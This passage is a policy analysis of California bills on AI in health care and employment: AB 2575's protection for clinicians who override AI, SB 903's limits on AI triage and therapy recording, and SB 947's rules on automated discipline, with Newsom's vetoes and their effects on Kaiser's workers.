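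Romeo reported in August that the bill would also require facilities to be more open with workers about AI's risks and how they use it. The final text omits that requirement, although Kaiser's refusal to list its AI systems is one of the unions' main grievances. Gonzalez said in a statement from National Nurses United (2026) that the bill ensured AI tools "do not replace our jobs", but the final text contains no protection against layoffs.

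Kaiser and the California Hospital Association signed a letter opposing the bill in March. David Simon, an association spokesperson, told Romeo that it would undermine AI's benefits for quality, cost and clinicians' well-being. The association wrote in *Urge Senators to Oppose Assembly Bill 2575* (2026) that hospitals shared the bill's goals of transparency and human responsibility, but that clinicians already had full authority over care.

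If clinicians do have that authority, a rule against punishing them for using it should be little burden to hospitals. The California Hospital Association's *AB 2575 (Ortega, D-Hayward)* objects more specifically that the bill would have barred hospitals from acting against a worker who overrode AI "even when a patient is harmed". This overstates the final version, which left workers bound by the usual standard of care. A hospital could still have fired a nurse for dangerous treatment, though a nurse who saw the firing as punishment for the override might have filed a complaint.

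Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, told Romeo that health care needs "room for safe experimentation with oversight" and that the bill risked locking in the status quo. Ortega replied that AI was already saving lives but "can also get it wrong", so workers and patients deserved protection. Wachter's concern applies more to a law that forbids certain uses of AI than to AB 2575, which would have let hospitals try any tool. Its liability rule might still have made some hospitals more cautious. A trial is also more informative if staff feel free to report the tool's errors.

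Newsom objected that the Labor Commissioner would have to decide questions about clinical standards, which are outside that office's expertise. Bihorac notes that Newsom gave no view on the liability rule. The bill partly addressed his concern, because the commissioner would not have had to make a final ruling on whether a worker met the standard of care.

But the problem would have remained. If a hospital said it had fired a nurse for missing obvious signs of a stroke, the commissioner would need to judge whether that was the real reason, which is difficult without some idea of how obvious the signs were. A new version could let the commissioner consult the nursing board, which would answer the objection and keep the protection.

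### SB 903 and AI in therapy

SB 903 would have done the most for therapists. Its sponsors included NUHW and professional associations for psychologists and for marriage and family therapists (California Legislature, 2026). The therapists' licensing board, the California State Board of Behavioral Sciences, supported the bill on condition that it be amended (*Bill Analysis*, 2026). Sen. Steve Padilla said that AI could be a tool for licensed professionals but "cannot be the professional itself".

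The final text of the bill, as given in GovBuddy's *SB 903* (2026), would have barred AI from triage or therapeutic decisions unless a licensed professional reviewed and approved the result. AI could still have given a patient a standard questionnaire, added up the score and sent it to a professional, but it could not have used the score to decide how urgent the patient's needs were or what level of care to offer.

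The e-visit falls on both sides of that line, because it scores the questionnaire and then recommends care. But SB 903 covered only "artificial intelligence", meaning a system that can "infer from the input it receives how to generate outputs". A fixed table of cutoffs arguably doesn't infer anything, so if Kaiser is right that the e-visit isn't AI, the bill might not have applied to it.

The existing rule on algorithms covers every kind of software but may not apply to triage, while SB 903 explicitly named triage but covered only AI. A law that covered triage by any kind of software would leave Kaiser far less room to argue. Even such a law would not have stopped clerks from reading a printed script, but section 1367.03 already addresses that practice.

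SB 903 would have required patients' consent before AI recorded or transcribed a therapy session. Patients would have had to know the tool's specific purpose, and they could have withdrawn consent later. Agreeing to general terms of use would not have counted as consent, and refusing would not have affected a patient's right to care. The bill allowed AI to help prepare therapy notes, so Kaiser could have kept using Abridge.

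The bill allowed verbal instead of written consent, as long as somebody documented it in the record. That might not have prevented the problem alleged in the Sharp HealthCare lawsuit, in which a patient says his record shows consent he never gave. The bill also limited training AI with therapy data, but it banned only uses "inconsistent with any applicable law", which would presumably already be illegal.

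SB 903's rules on responsibility for AI tools would have been more useful to therapists worried about pressure to use Abridge. An employer that required or authorized an AI tool would have been responsible for ensuring that its use complied with the bill. Therapists could not have been disciplined under the bill for a fault in a required tool that they couldn't control.

The bill would have allowed some AI therapy. Software could have talked directly with patients without a professional's approval if the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared it for that use and it complied with federal privacy law, but a professional would still have had to approve its therapeutic decisions. The bill also would not have stopped Kaiser from replacing therapists with clerks or outside therapists.

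SB 903 passed the Senate by 40 votes to 0 and the Assembly by 74 to 1, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). Newsom still vetoed it. He considered its restrictions too broad, particularly the requirement that a professional approve routine screening decisions, and he invited further work on the issue.

Approving those decisions looks manageable for Kaiser. If 2,000 people a week used an automated system and a clinician spent two minutes on each result, the reviews would take about 67 hours a week, or less than two full-time jobs. At 10,000 people a week, they would take more than eight full-time jobs. Two minutes is too short for a proper assessment, so these reviews would mostly catch glaring errors, such as sending an ordinary booking link to someone with the highest possible scores. A small clinic with few licensed staff might find the requirement harder to meet.

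The legislature could override either veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, but overrides are rare. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so a new version of either bill would probably go to his successor. He did leave open the possibility of a special session on AI, according to ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

### SB 947 and automated management

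SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", was McNerney's second attempt. Newsom vetoed the first, SB 7, in October 2025. SB 7 also covered hiring and promotion, and Newsom objected to its "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools", HR Dive reported. A broader bill on automated decisions, AB 1018, did not reach Newsom that year.

McNerney rewrote the proposal to answer the veto, according to Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 No Robo Bosses Act* (2026). The new law bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. Employers that rely primarily on one must notify the worker, provide access to data and have a person review the decision. These rules take effect on July 1, 2027, according to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026).

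The ban on relying solely on software will probably change little for Kaiser's call center nurses, because they say managers are the ones who call them to meetings and question long calls. The rules on relying mainly on software could be more useful. If Kaiser disciplined a nurse mainly because of an automated score, the nurse would get notice and could see data behind the score. But a low monthly score may not count as discipline.

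Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at Kaiser, told Johnson that software designed to score her empathy had been a problem because she has a hoarse voice. Nurses had feared this kind of error from the tone-of-voice tool. Pillion called the governor's decisions "a big win for us", though she was unhappy about the vetoes. SB 947 wouldn't stop Kaiser from bringing such a tool back, but it would make it riskier to punish someone based on its scores.

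Newsom also signed two laws on workplace surveillance. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) mentions a ban on surveillance tools in workplace bathrooms, but doesn't explain how either law treats software that listens to calls.

The same announcement describes a new duty for employers to disclose when AI has caused a mass layoff. Kaiser did not say whether AI was a cause of its 216 job cuts in the fall of 2025, but it might have to if it made similar cuts again. The duty might not cover clinicians Kaiser moves to other work, or posts it leaves empty, as may have happened on the Walnut Creek triage team.
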